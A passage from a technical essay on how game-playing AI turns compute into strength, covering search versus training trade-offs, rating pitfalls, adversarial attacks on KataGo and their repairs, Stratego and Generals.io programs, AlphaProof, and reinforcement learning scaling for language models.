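These figures assume that every forward pass takes the same amount of compute. If the longer training run uses a larger network, the developer has to count operations instead of passes. The figures also apply an exchange rate from one small game across a wide range of compute budgets, so they illustrate the method and don't predict results in chess.

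The calculation also leaves out time, which often matters more than total compute. Thousands of machines can share the training, but a search has to finish before the clock runs out, and each simulation depends on earlier ones. The plan that uses the least compute for 10,000 moves needs 460,000 simulations per move. A chip that evaluates 64,000 positions per second would take more than seven seconds per move, even with every batch full. Someone with a lot of parallel hardware and a short time limit may therefore reasonably use far more compute for training than the formula's optimum.

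The rate at which search compute can substitute for training compute is unlikely to be constant in every game. In Braun's chess tests, going from 100 to 1,000 simulations improved playing strength more than three times as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. For the rate to stay constant, the gains from extra training would have to shrink in the same proportion as the gains from search as the search gets deeper, and Braun did not test whether they do.

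### Why one can replace the other

Compute spent on a single move can replace compute spent on months of training. According to Jones, this is because search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play across every position that might arise. Search can therefore achieve a lot with little compute, but its result is good for only one move, whereas training takes a lot of compute but improves every later move.

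Training and search are also closely connected in AlphaZero, because the program trains its network to predict the results of earlier searches. With the improved network, it can either move sooner or search from a better starting point and find a stronger move.

Extra search can only make up for a small network to a limited extent. Braun trained a network with about 470,000 weights, 13.4 times fewer than his full network, on positions from a stored replay buffer. It needed 100,000 simulations per move to reach a rating of 2,873, about the same as the full network reached with 1,000.

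It could not run nearly that many more simulations in the same time. In an earlier test, Braun compared another small network with a teacher 13.2 times its size. The small network was 291 Elo weaker when both ran 64 simulations. In the time the teacher took to run 64, the small network could run only 186, which still left it 166 Elo weaker. It matched the teacher only with 850 simulations, a number based on the arithmetic in each pass that ignored the time spent walking the tree and running the chip. A developer who hopes to replace a large network with a small one and more search should therefore time both on the actual hardware.

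### Chess without search

In the extreme case, a program does all its computation before the game except what it needs to choose each move without looking ahead. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to play this way using positions from human games. They reported grandmaster-level play.

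The training labels, however, came from Stockfish, which uses search. The finished player can play without searching because its network learned to imitate the results of Stockfish's searches, so a fair account of its training compute has to include those searches. The result shows how much of a chess engine's judgement a network can store, but not that a program could have reached that level without search at any stage.

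The method also lacks AlphaZero's feedback loop, so a network trained on a fixed set of Stockfish labels has nothing better to learn from once it matches them. Because Stockfish uses search to produce those labels, a better example of learning without search is QZero, the Go program that reached roughly AlphaGo's level with no search in its training.

Ruoss and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing training positions. According to Neumann and Gros, the network solved chess puzzles better when it was trained on every position equally often than when positions appeared as often as they do in human games. Common openings dominate real games, so with sampling in proportion to frequency, many training examples repeat positions the network has already learned. Self-play has the same problem, and one way to address it is to start some games from unusual positions.

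### What small experiments cannot predict

Jones's sevenfold rule worked across seven board sizes, but extrapolating it to much larger boards gives implausible results. Under the rule, an 11×11 Hex board would need 49 times the compute of a 9×9 board, which is a reasonable guess, but a 19×19 board would need 7^10, or about 280 million, times as much. No one has tested the rule over that range, and a program might play very well on a 19×19 board long before it plays perfectly.

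Each of these trends also ends at perfect play. In Connect Four, ratings rose steadily with network size until the players were within about 10 Elo of a perfect solver, then stopped rising. Extrapolating from only the weaker players would have predicted ratings that no player can reach. Nobody knows how far the best chess and Go programs are from perfect play.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, deal with such bends by fitting a curve whose slope can change. With one break, their formula is

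*y* = *a* + *b* *x*^(−*c*₀) (1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁*f*),

where *y* is the measure of performance and *x* is the resource, such as training compute. Leaving aside the constant *a*, the curve is close to a power law with exponent −*c*₀ when *x* is well below *d*, and one with exponent −(*c*₀ + *c*₁) when *x* is well above it. The constant *f* controls how sudden the change is. The curve fitted the Connect Four results for compute, data and network size, and it predicted points that Caballero and colleagues had held back. It did the same for one of Jones's Hex networks as the number of search nodes increased.

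A more flexible curve still has to be fitted to data from the right range. Caballero and colleagues trained networks to add four-digit numbers and found that performance improved sharply at around 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only after including runs with at least 720 examples, well past that bend. A developer whose experiments all lie on one side of a bend may not be able to tell that it is coming.

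Measuring a network's errors is not an easy substitute for playing matches. Neumann and Gros used a perfect solver to label Connect Four positions reached by random moves. The networks' ratings had improved steadily with size, but the error of their value estimates on these positions barely changed and rose for the largest networks. In the 2024 study, larger networks had clearly lower errors on solver-labelled positions ranked by how often they occur in play. The random positions were probably a poor test because strong players would rarely reach them.

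The ratings are more reliable, but they depend on the pool of opponents and can hide losses to unusual opponents. Neumann and Gros checked for this by rating their Connect Four players only against a perfect solver weakened by different amounts. They found almost the same relation between network size and strength.

Changes in method are the hardest thing to account for when forecasting strength from compute. KataGo matched ELF OpenGo with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Fifty times more compute would add about 850 Elo at the Hex rate of 500 Elo per tenfold increase, and about 370 Elo at the Connect Four rate. A forecast based on ELF OpenGo's results would have badly overestimated the hardware needed for a program of KataGo's strength. The scaling laws describe how strength grows with compute for one method, and a better method can change both the starting point and the slope.

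More compute can also stop making a method stronger. When Braun continued training after his main chess run, strength levelled off similarly at 64 and 400 simulations per move. He expects further training to add only tens of Elo, and thinks that gaining the roughly 400 Elo needed to reach the top of his Stockfish scale would probably require a different recipe. At the Hex rate, 400 Elo would take only about six times the compute. For the next attempt, Braun is considering a much larger network, deeper searches during self-play, less reuse of each position and a larger replay buffer. Each would change how much compute the run needs or how old its training data are, and he has not yet tested which would add the most strength for the same compute.

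## Checking that the measured strength is real

A rating describes how a player scores against the opponents it has played. In self-play, most of those opponents are earlier copies of the same program, so the rating can keep rising while the program gets no better against other opponents.

### Beating one's own predecessors

Suppose three networks get these expected scores against each other.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
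|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 30% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% |
| C | 70% | 30% | – |

Game results can be non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose training starts with network C, then produces B, then A, and finally C again, with each network scoring 70% against the one before it. A 70% score corresponds to a lead of 147 Elo, so a developer who compares each network only with its predecessor would rate the four at 0, 147, 294 and 442, although the last is identical to the first. Every step would have passed AlphaGo Zero's evaluation, which required a 55% win rate against the current network.

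Rating all three networks together removes the false gain but hides the cycle. Each scores 50% overall, so they get equal ratings, and the Elo formula predicts even matches where the real results are 70–30. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) proposes a rating that can describe such cases, with two numbers per player, *u* and *v*. The logarithm of player *i*'s odds of beating player *j* is

*u*_i *v*_j − *u*_j *v*_i.

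If *v* is 1 for everyone, this is an ordinary difference between ratings. Three players spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.99 reproduce the table above. But two numbers per player don't give a simple ranking. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) points out that most work on rating systems avoids the issue by assuming that results are transitive.

Training can inflate a rating without completing a cycle. If a new network gains partly by exploiting its predecessor's habits, that part of the gain disappears against other opponents.

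A narrow set of openings can also make a measurement misleading. If two programs always play the move with the most simulations and nothing in their searches is random, they repeat the same game whenever they start from the same position with the same colours. A match of 100 games from the normal starting position could then contain only two different games.

### When cycles matter

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that cycles are common among mediocre players and rare among very strong ones. It compares a game's strategies to a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling.

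"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each player uses its first moves to encode an identifying number in the stones on its half of the board. Both players then look up the pair of numbers in a table that lists the winner, and the other player loses on purpose. The table can list any results, including ones that form an enormous cycle. No serious player would use these strategies, so the proof gives little evidence about cycles between good programs.

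To study more ordinary play, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players per game, mostly by varying the depth and random seed of a search. The cycles were largest among players of medium strength, and *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in over 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess). Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with a player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a critical size almost always reached the strongest player.

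This suggests that a strong program can safely train against very few opponents. But the players in these samples had not trained to exploit any opponent, and the Go games used a 3×3 board. A specialised opponent could create a cycle that does not appear in the samples.

### An attacker that loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such an opponent against KataGo. Their attacker started with random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it planned against KataGo instead of a copy of itself. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights directly. Since a beginner would lose every game to the full program, they started with an early version of KataGo and gradually moved to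 later versions and deeper search.

The first attacker, a program trained to beat KataGo, took only 20 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. After KataGo was patched with a simple restriction on passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

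Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against the patched version. The new attacker won by a different method, capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones, and this method also worked against the original program. The attacker used 600 simulations per move in these games.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
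| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Search clearly helps KataGo, although 50 games are too few to measure the last two win rates precisely. The 95% interval for the 72% figure runs from about 58% to 84%.

The attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo, a superhuman program, corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo, yet human amateurs beat the attacker. KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three form a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues' simplest model divides a game into layers in which every player beats everyone in the layers below. A cycle cannot cross layers, so this model would have to put KataGo in the same layer as the amateurs.

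The attacker's training took 2,223 GPU-days. This was only 14% of the compute used to train KataGo up to that point, but more than four times the compute of KataGo's original 19-day run.

### What the network misjudges

In Go, connected stones are captured together when the opponent fills the last empty point next to them. The attacker gets KataGo to connect its stones in a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

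One theory is that the network judges a group by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. This works for almost every shape in normal play, but in a ring the same information could come back around and be counted twice. A commenter on the forum post *Go has been un-solved* thinks there is a more than 70% chance that the cause is roughly this, combined with a lack of examples in the training data. Wang and colleagues found some related evidence inside the network. Changing one stone to break a ring strongly altered a few of its internal features, and later training on ring positions altered the same features in a similar way.

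Human players can copy the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 simulations per move.

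The computer attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. According to a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the programs misjudge the same final positions, but the attacker had memorised specific ways of leading KataGo into them. Human players could adapt, and have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

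### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's public training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the newest large network, even with KataGo limited to 32 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the same network, with KataGo using 4,096 simulations.

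*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other repairs. One repair alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The other repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly.

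The table shows the results when the researchers trained new attackers against each version. The 27% figure comes from their summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's simulations | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
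| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. Finding this attack took only 6% as much compute as training KataGo, though the attack works less well when KataGo searches deeply.

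The nine-round defence shows how progress against known opponents can mislead. The final defender usually beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, including those it had not faced recently. But the last attacker, trained with 26% of the defender's compute, won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. The separate attacker needed less than 5% of the defender's compute to win most games at 512 simulations.

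Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternated the two and reported a large reduction in the attack's success rate, which had been 70% on average. Tseng and colleagues note that this network resists a set of known ring positions better but is still vulnerable to them. KataGo released a transformer design in 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* says it gives significantly stronger analysis at the same number of simulations. Better analysis of normal games doesn't show that the weakness is gone, and there seem to be no published tests of the new design against freshly trained attackers. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator still counts circular groups among the problems for Go programs.

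### More compute, or a limit of self-play?

An optimistic explanation is that KataGo has had too little search and too few examples of rings. The attacker's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, and a small number of special training games made the original attacker harmless. In the nine-round experiment, training attackers to find weaknesses took 18 times as much compute as training defenders against the known attacks. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo take an impractical amount of compute.

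Search alone looks like a poor way to close the gap. KataGo's results against the attacker convert to a deficit of about 620 Elo points at 4,096 simulations per move, 260 at a million and 160 at ten million. If it kept gaining 100 to 150 points per tenfold increase, it would need roughly 100 million to 500 million simulations per move to win half its games against an opponent that amateurs can beat. At an hour per ten million simulations, each move would take 10 to 50 hours. This is a rough extrapolation from small samples, but no sensible time limit would allow so much search.

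On a pessimistic reading, self-play inherently leaves such gaps. If a network wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, it won't try to capture its opponent's ring or protect its own. Both sides make the same mistake, so the games rarely correct it. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable strategy, but a program that mostly plays its latest version doesn't have that guarantee.

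Tseng and colleagues' transformer supports this reading because it learned from its own games and had the same weakness despite its different design. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it without further training. Convolution is therefore an unlikely cause, but the weakness could still come from neural networks in general rather than self-play, since the transformer used both.

The nine-round experiment suggests that self-play only partly explains the vulnerability. Its defenders played many games against attackers that built rings, yet they failed against slightly different rings that humans find no harder to handle. Self-play probably explains why KataGo's earlier training hadn't exposed the problem, but the network's failure to generalise from later examples is a separate weakness. More compute has made attacks harder but has not yet reliably stopped them.

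Training with a varied population of opponents might do better. Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods that search directly for strategies no opponent can exploit, one of which has worked in the board game Stratego. No one has yet shown that either approach fixes this problem in Go.

### Choosing opponents and search budgets

Developers should test a program against opponents that learned in a different way. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would have been poor checks on KataGo's treatment of rings of stones, because they had the same blind spot. In a small enough game, a perfect solver is the best check. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes a test that compared two leading programs for Awari, a version of Oware, with a database of perfect play. The programs, which people had assumed were almost perfect, chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

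Matches against strong humans can also show that a program is weaker than people thought. In July 2026, after months of studying KataGo, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought he might need six. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that the head start was worth about 18 points and that KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The newspapers describe wins through territory and a fight in the centre, not through the ring attack.

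Three games are weak evidence, however. A player with a 25% chance of winning each game would win at least two of three about 16% of the time. The result is also hard to convert into a rating for even games, because a handicap makes KataGo start behind, and Shin observed that it doesn't take desperate risks in that position.

Testers should fix each side's search budget in advance and report it with the result. Braun counts simulations instead of seconds, so a faster computer or another job running in the background doesn't change the amount of search. If the programs use networks of different sizes, a second match with equal time shows which is stronger in practice. Testing several budgets also helps, because a weakness that is obvious at one budget can be nearly invisible at another, as the separate attacker in the nine-round experiment showed.

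Testing a player against several opponents can show whether one rating describes it well. At 100,000 simulations per move, Braun's program was rated 3,247 against one strength of Stockfish and 3,251 against another. At 100 simulations, the two ratings were 128 Elo apart, and their 95% intervals didn't overlap. Both opponents were Stockfish, so even the close agreement at 100,000 simulations doesn't rule out a weakness that Stockfish never exploits.

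### Openings and the number of games

Each opening should appear twice, with the players swapping colours. Suppose two equally strong programs use openings in which White scores 80%. If one of them happens to play White in 60 of 100 games, its expected score is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%,

which looks like a lead of 42 Elo. With paired games, the expected score is 50%. Braun used 50 openings for each 100-game match, which also prevented the programs from repeating one or two games. The openings should include some that the program rarely chooses in self-play.

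The margin of error depends on the number of games and how often they are drawn. Braun's program won 25, drew 56 and lost 19 of its games in the match that gave the 3,251 rating. That is a score of 53%, and the variance of a single game's score is

0.25 × 1² + 0.56 × 0.5² − 0.53² = 0.109.

The standard error over 100 games is √(0.109/100), or 3.3 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 6.5 points either way, or 45 Elo, in line with Braun's published interval of 3,206 to 3,297. Reducing the margin to 10 Elo would take about 2,000 games at the same draw rate, or about 4,600 without draws. These calculations treat the games as independent. In a paired match, the two games in each pair share an opening, so it is better to calculate the variance from each pair's total score.

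Choosing the highest-rated of many checkpoints adds another error. If 20 equally strong networks each play a match with a standard error of 23 Elo, the highest rating will be about 43 Elo too high on average. The developer should therefore retest the chosen network with new games. Wang and colleagues tracked their attacker with 50 games per checkpoint, then used about 1,000 games to measure the best one.

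### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

None of these matches would necessarily have revealed KataGo's problem with rings. For that, a developer needs to train an opponent against a frozen copy of the finished player. The worst possible result for a player π is called its exploitability. In a symmetric zero-sum game, it is

exploitability(π) = max_σ *f*(σ, π),

where *f*(σ, π) is the average result for an opponent σ, from −1 for always losing to +1 for always winning. A player that nobody can beat on average has an exploitability of 0. The attacker's 97.3% win rate gives an average result of 0.973 − 0.027, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 simulations is at least about 0.95.

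An attack gives only a lower bound on how vulnerable a system is, because a better attacker might exist. Three of the defenders in the nine-round experiment seemed fairly safe against the attackers trained for them. The last attacker beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. Developers should therefore try several attackers from different starting points and report how much compute each one used.

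Testers should also play the attacker against ordinary opponents. If it beats them too, it may simply be a stronger player. If it loses to weak players, as the KataGo attacker did, it has found a specific flaw in the system being tested.

In the cases above where Tseng and colleagues give a compute share for the ring attack, their successful attackers used between 5% and 26% of the defender's training compute. A developer planning a large run could set aside a similar share for this test. Games against a frozen player are as independent of one another as self-play games, so the same actors can play them.

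## Which tasks allow the same conversion

AlphaZero can turn thousands of machines into playing strength because board games meet four conditions:

- A program can simulate the game cheaply and exactly. Applying the rules of Go takes almost no computation, so the hardware spends its time on the network.
- Every game ends with an unambiguous result, which nobody has to judge.
- The opponent improves along with the player, so the games stay difficult enough to learn from.
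- Search chooses better moves than the policy, which gives the network a target for every position.

Few tasks outside board games meet all four conditions. Several programs have done well without one or more of them, but each needed a substitute for what was missing.

### Learning the rules

MuZero searches without being given the rules. One network turns the program's observations into an internal state, an array of numbers. A second network takes an internal state and a move, and predicts the next internal state and any reward. A third gives the policy and value. The search grows its tree from these predictions and never runs the game.

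In training, MuZero starts from a stored position, feeds the next five moves of that game through the second network, and adds up its errors in predicting reward, value and policy at each step. The internal state only has to lead to the right predictions, so it doesn't have to resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go.

Training with a learned model still requires the real game, because the actors have to find out what their moves lead to and who won. For its main Atari results, MuZero played 20 billion frames of each game, which would take more than ten years at normal speed. That is feasible with a fast simulator but not with a single robot. MuZero Reanalyze needs far fewer frames because it reruns the search on stored positions.

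The model's errors also limit the search. Each prediction is the input to the next, so errors can build up with depth, and the search may select a line only because the model overestimates its value. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches much longer than those used in training. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate. Exact rules therefore help but aren't essential. Oren and colleagues list learned models, chance events and continuous actions among the settings where MCTS has worked.

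### Why hidden information defeats ordinary search

Hidden information causes a more basic problem, because a position no longer has a value of its own. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player arranges 40 pieces without showing the opponent what they are. Advancing a weak piece as a bluff works only if the player also advances strong pieces the same way often enough, so the value of the move depends on what the player would have done with other pieces.

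Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. If the opponent chooses evenly among the three options, each of the player's moves has an average payoff of 0. A search that compares averages may therefore play rock every time, and an opponent who notices will then always play paper.

Another approach, guessing the hidden pieces and searching as if both players could see them, can choose the wrong move. Suppose one of two enemy pieces is the flag, with equal probability. Attacking the flag wins (+1), attacking the other piece loses (−1), and a safe alternative is worth 0.2. In each guessed arrangement, the search attacks the flag, so it values attacking at +1. But the player doesn't know which piece is the flag, so attacking is worth 0 on average, and the safe move is better.

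Successful poker programs search over the hands each player could hold. Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Both computed a rough strategy in advance through self-play, then refined it by searching during the game. Pluribus needed about 12,400 processor core-hours for its rough strategy, or eight days on one 64-core server, which suggests that search during the game can save a lot of computation beforehand.

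But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that such methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A Texas hold'em player can have any of 1,326 hands, while the pieces in Stratego can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways.

### A network that guesses the hidden pieces

Sokota and colleagues' Stratego program, Ataraxos, learns by self-play without search. Both sides sample their moves from the policy, and training makes successful moves more likely. In games with hidden information, such training can cycle through strategies. Ataraxos damps the cycles by penalising the policy for moving too far from random play or from the policy that generated the games. The penalty for moving away from random play and the size of the updates both start large and shrink during training.

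A second network, the belief network, then learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It trains on self-play games, where the true pieces are recorded. Before each move of a real game, Ataraxos uses this network to sample arrangements that are likely given the game so far. For each candidate move, it plays on from these arrangements, with the move network choosing for both sides, and averages the values of the positions it reaches. Because the search compares moves only after averaging over the arrangements, it would correctly value an attack on either piece in the flag example at 0.

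Ataraxos uses these averages, *Q*, to adjust the policy *P* for the current decision. With the settings from its main match, the adjustment amounts to

π(*a*) ∝ exp((*Q*(*a*) + 0.02 log *P*(*a*) + 0.002 log *M*(*a*)) / 0.022),

where *M* is random play. Suppose the policy gives two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the search finds that the second is better by 0.02. If *M* is equal for both, the second move's probability rises to 0.63. Ataraxos samples its move from π, so it remains hard to predict.

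The term with *P* keeps the result close to the policy. Without it, Ataraxos's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, far below the 2,095 of the network with no search. Sokota and colleagues think that search without the term exploits habits of the move network that other opponents don't share. Search can therefore make a good policy much worse in a game with hidden information.

The program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew it would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against other attendees.

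Training Ataraxos took 16 H100 GPUs for a week, plus four more for four days to train the belief network, and cost less than $8,000 in total. DeepMind's earlier program, DeepNash, did not reach the level of the best humans, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that training it would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. That estimate relies partly on a DeepNash developer's memory of how long the run took, but Ataraxos would still be far cheaper even if the estimate were off by a large amount.

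Ataraxos benefited from a game that takes little compute to simulate. Its self-play took 208 billion steps. At 10 million board updates per second, the speed its developers aimed for, one GPU could simulate all of them in less than six hours, or 0.2% of the main run's GPU time. OpenAI Five, by contrast, needed tens of thousands of processor cores just to run Dota 2.

Search added only 123 Elo to the Stratego program Ataraxos, although each move took about 300 times as long as with the network alone. In Braun's chess tests, the first 100 simulations added about 800 Elo. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because strong Stratego players randomise, which compresses rating differences. But Sokota and colleagues also expect the gain to be limited, because their search imitates a single training update, however much computation it uses.

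The same approach set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and in *dou dizhu*, a card game in which two players team up against a third. So it isn't limited to games between two opposing players.

### Superhuman play without search

In *Generals.io*, an online strategy game, two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base, but they can see only the area around their own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained to play it with PPO, the method used to train OpenAI Five. The program has no search or belief network, and it always trained against its current version.

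After seven days of training on four GPUs, the program came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings on the public ladder. It won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever, and 32 of 50 against the other top-rated human. Turns last half a second, which probably favours a program over a human, but the program also beat the strongest earlier bots in 35 of 36 games, losing the other because of a connection failure.

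The program seems to have learned to guess the base's location without a separate belief network. Straka and colleagues found that one part of the program's network focuses on where the enemy base is likely to be. After the players had met but before the base was visible, the 3×3 block it focused on was at most one block away from the block containing the base 79% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing. A separate belief network may be useful mainly for search, which needs complete arrangements to play from.

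An unambiguous result helps training only if the program's games reach one. On a full-size map, a random player hardly ever captures the base, so a program that starts with random play would learn almost nothing from its first games. Straka and colleagues began with the bases two to six steps apart and moved them further apart as the program improved.

Without search, most of the computation goes into learning. Both programs reduced it by training on only about a quarter of the moves, those whose results differed most from the network's predictions. If choosing a move takes one forward pass and learning from it takes the equivalent of three, the computation per move falls from 4 passes to 1 + 3/4 = 1.75, a reduction by a factor of about 2.3. In practice, Ataraxos's training cycles became about 2.5 times faster and the Generals program's about twice as fast.

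These results show that search is the easiest of the four conditions to give up when simulation is fast enough. Straka and colleagues' simulator runs up to 42.8 million turns per second on one GPU, about 4,900 times the peak speed of the previous simulator on a 64-thread processor. They didn't test search in *Generals.io*, so it could still be useful there.

### A proof checker instead of an opponent

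Mathematics has no opponent, but when a formal proof is written in the programming language Lean, a small trusted program can check every step exactly. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which adapts AlphaZero's method to Lean.

In AlphaProof, a position is the list of statements that remain to be proved, and a move is a line of Lean code that transforms them. Since the number of possible moves is unlimited, the search samples some from the network. If a move splits the problem into several parts, the system must prove all of them, and the value reflects the hardest part. The system loses one point per move, so the value estimates how many steps remain on the longest branch.

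A prover needs a supply of problems, whereas Go always starts from the same empty board. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. A matchmaking system distributed the statements and search budgets to the actors, which could work independently.

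Before reinforcement learning, AlphaProof's network was trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and then on 300,000 steps from human proofs, so it did not start from random play. The reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs for 20 days.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof can also continue training on variants of a single problem, such as simpler or more general versions. The table shows the share of problems it solved with different amounts of computation per problem.

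| Method and computation per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad | Putnam university competition |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long solved about 11 percentage points more of the problems. Training on variants solved even more, but at 500 TPU-days per problem, using it on 160 problems would take as much computation as the whole main training run.

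At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, each after two to three days of training on variants, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, because a wrong translation, though harmless in training, would have meant solving the wrong problem. *Aristotle* (2025) reported that another system combining proof search with Lean reached gold-medal-level performance on the 2025 problems.

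### Many attempts at the same problem

Language models can learn in a similar way from mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. No tree search is necessary. If *r*_i is the result of attempt *i*, the method judges that attempt by

advantage_i = *r*_i − the average result of all attempts at the same problem.

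If every attempt at a problem fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, 16 attempts all fail in 85% of cases, but 256 attempts all fail in only 8%. *BroRL* (2025) reports that performance levels off after thousands of updates, and uses many more attempts per problem to get past this plateau. The extra attempts also nearly doubled generation speed on its hardware by using the GPUs' arithmetic units more fully.

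The division of labour resembles AlphaZero's, with some GPUs generating attempts and others training the model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how the results depend on computation. They fit the share of problems solved, *R*, with

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*),

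where *C* is the training compute, *R*₀ is the starting level, *A* is the ceiling and *B* controls how quickly the model approaches it. At *C*_mid, the model has made half of its possible gain. If *B* is 1, it makes 80% of the gain with 4 times that compute, 90% with 9 times and 95% with 19 times.

This is closer to the scaling laws for games than it looks. If a player's strength grows as *C*^α, the Elo formula gives it an expected score against a fixed opponent of

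1 / (1 + (*C*₀/*C*)^α),

where *C*₀ is the compute at which the two are equal. The curve has the same shape, but its ceiling is always 1. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison of training methods, even the best had a ceiling of only 0.61.

The ceiling may be lower partly because the model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of about 53,000 problems, whereas in self-play a stronger opponent keeps producing new positions. The method itself also contributes to the ceiling, because the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

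Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. They also found that a method can look better in a short run but have a lower ceiling, so a developer should compare fitted curves as well as early results.

The choice of measure affects how well such predictions work. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that Elo scores were much more predictable than average rewards in two video-game environments. Its scaling laws held for runs with up to 100 times the compute.

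Stale data is a bigger problem here than in AlphaZero, for the same reason as with PPO. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when the learner was at most eight updates ahead of the generators, whereas AlphaGo Zero could learn from positions that were tens of thousands of updates old.

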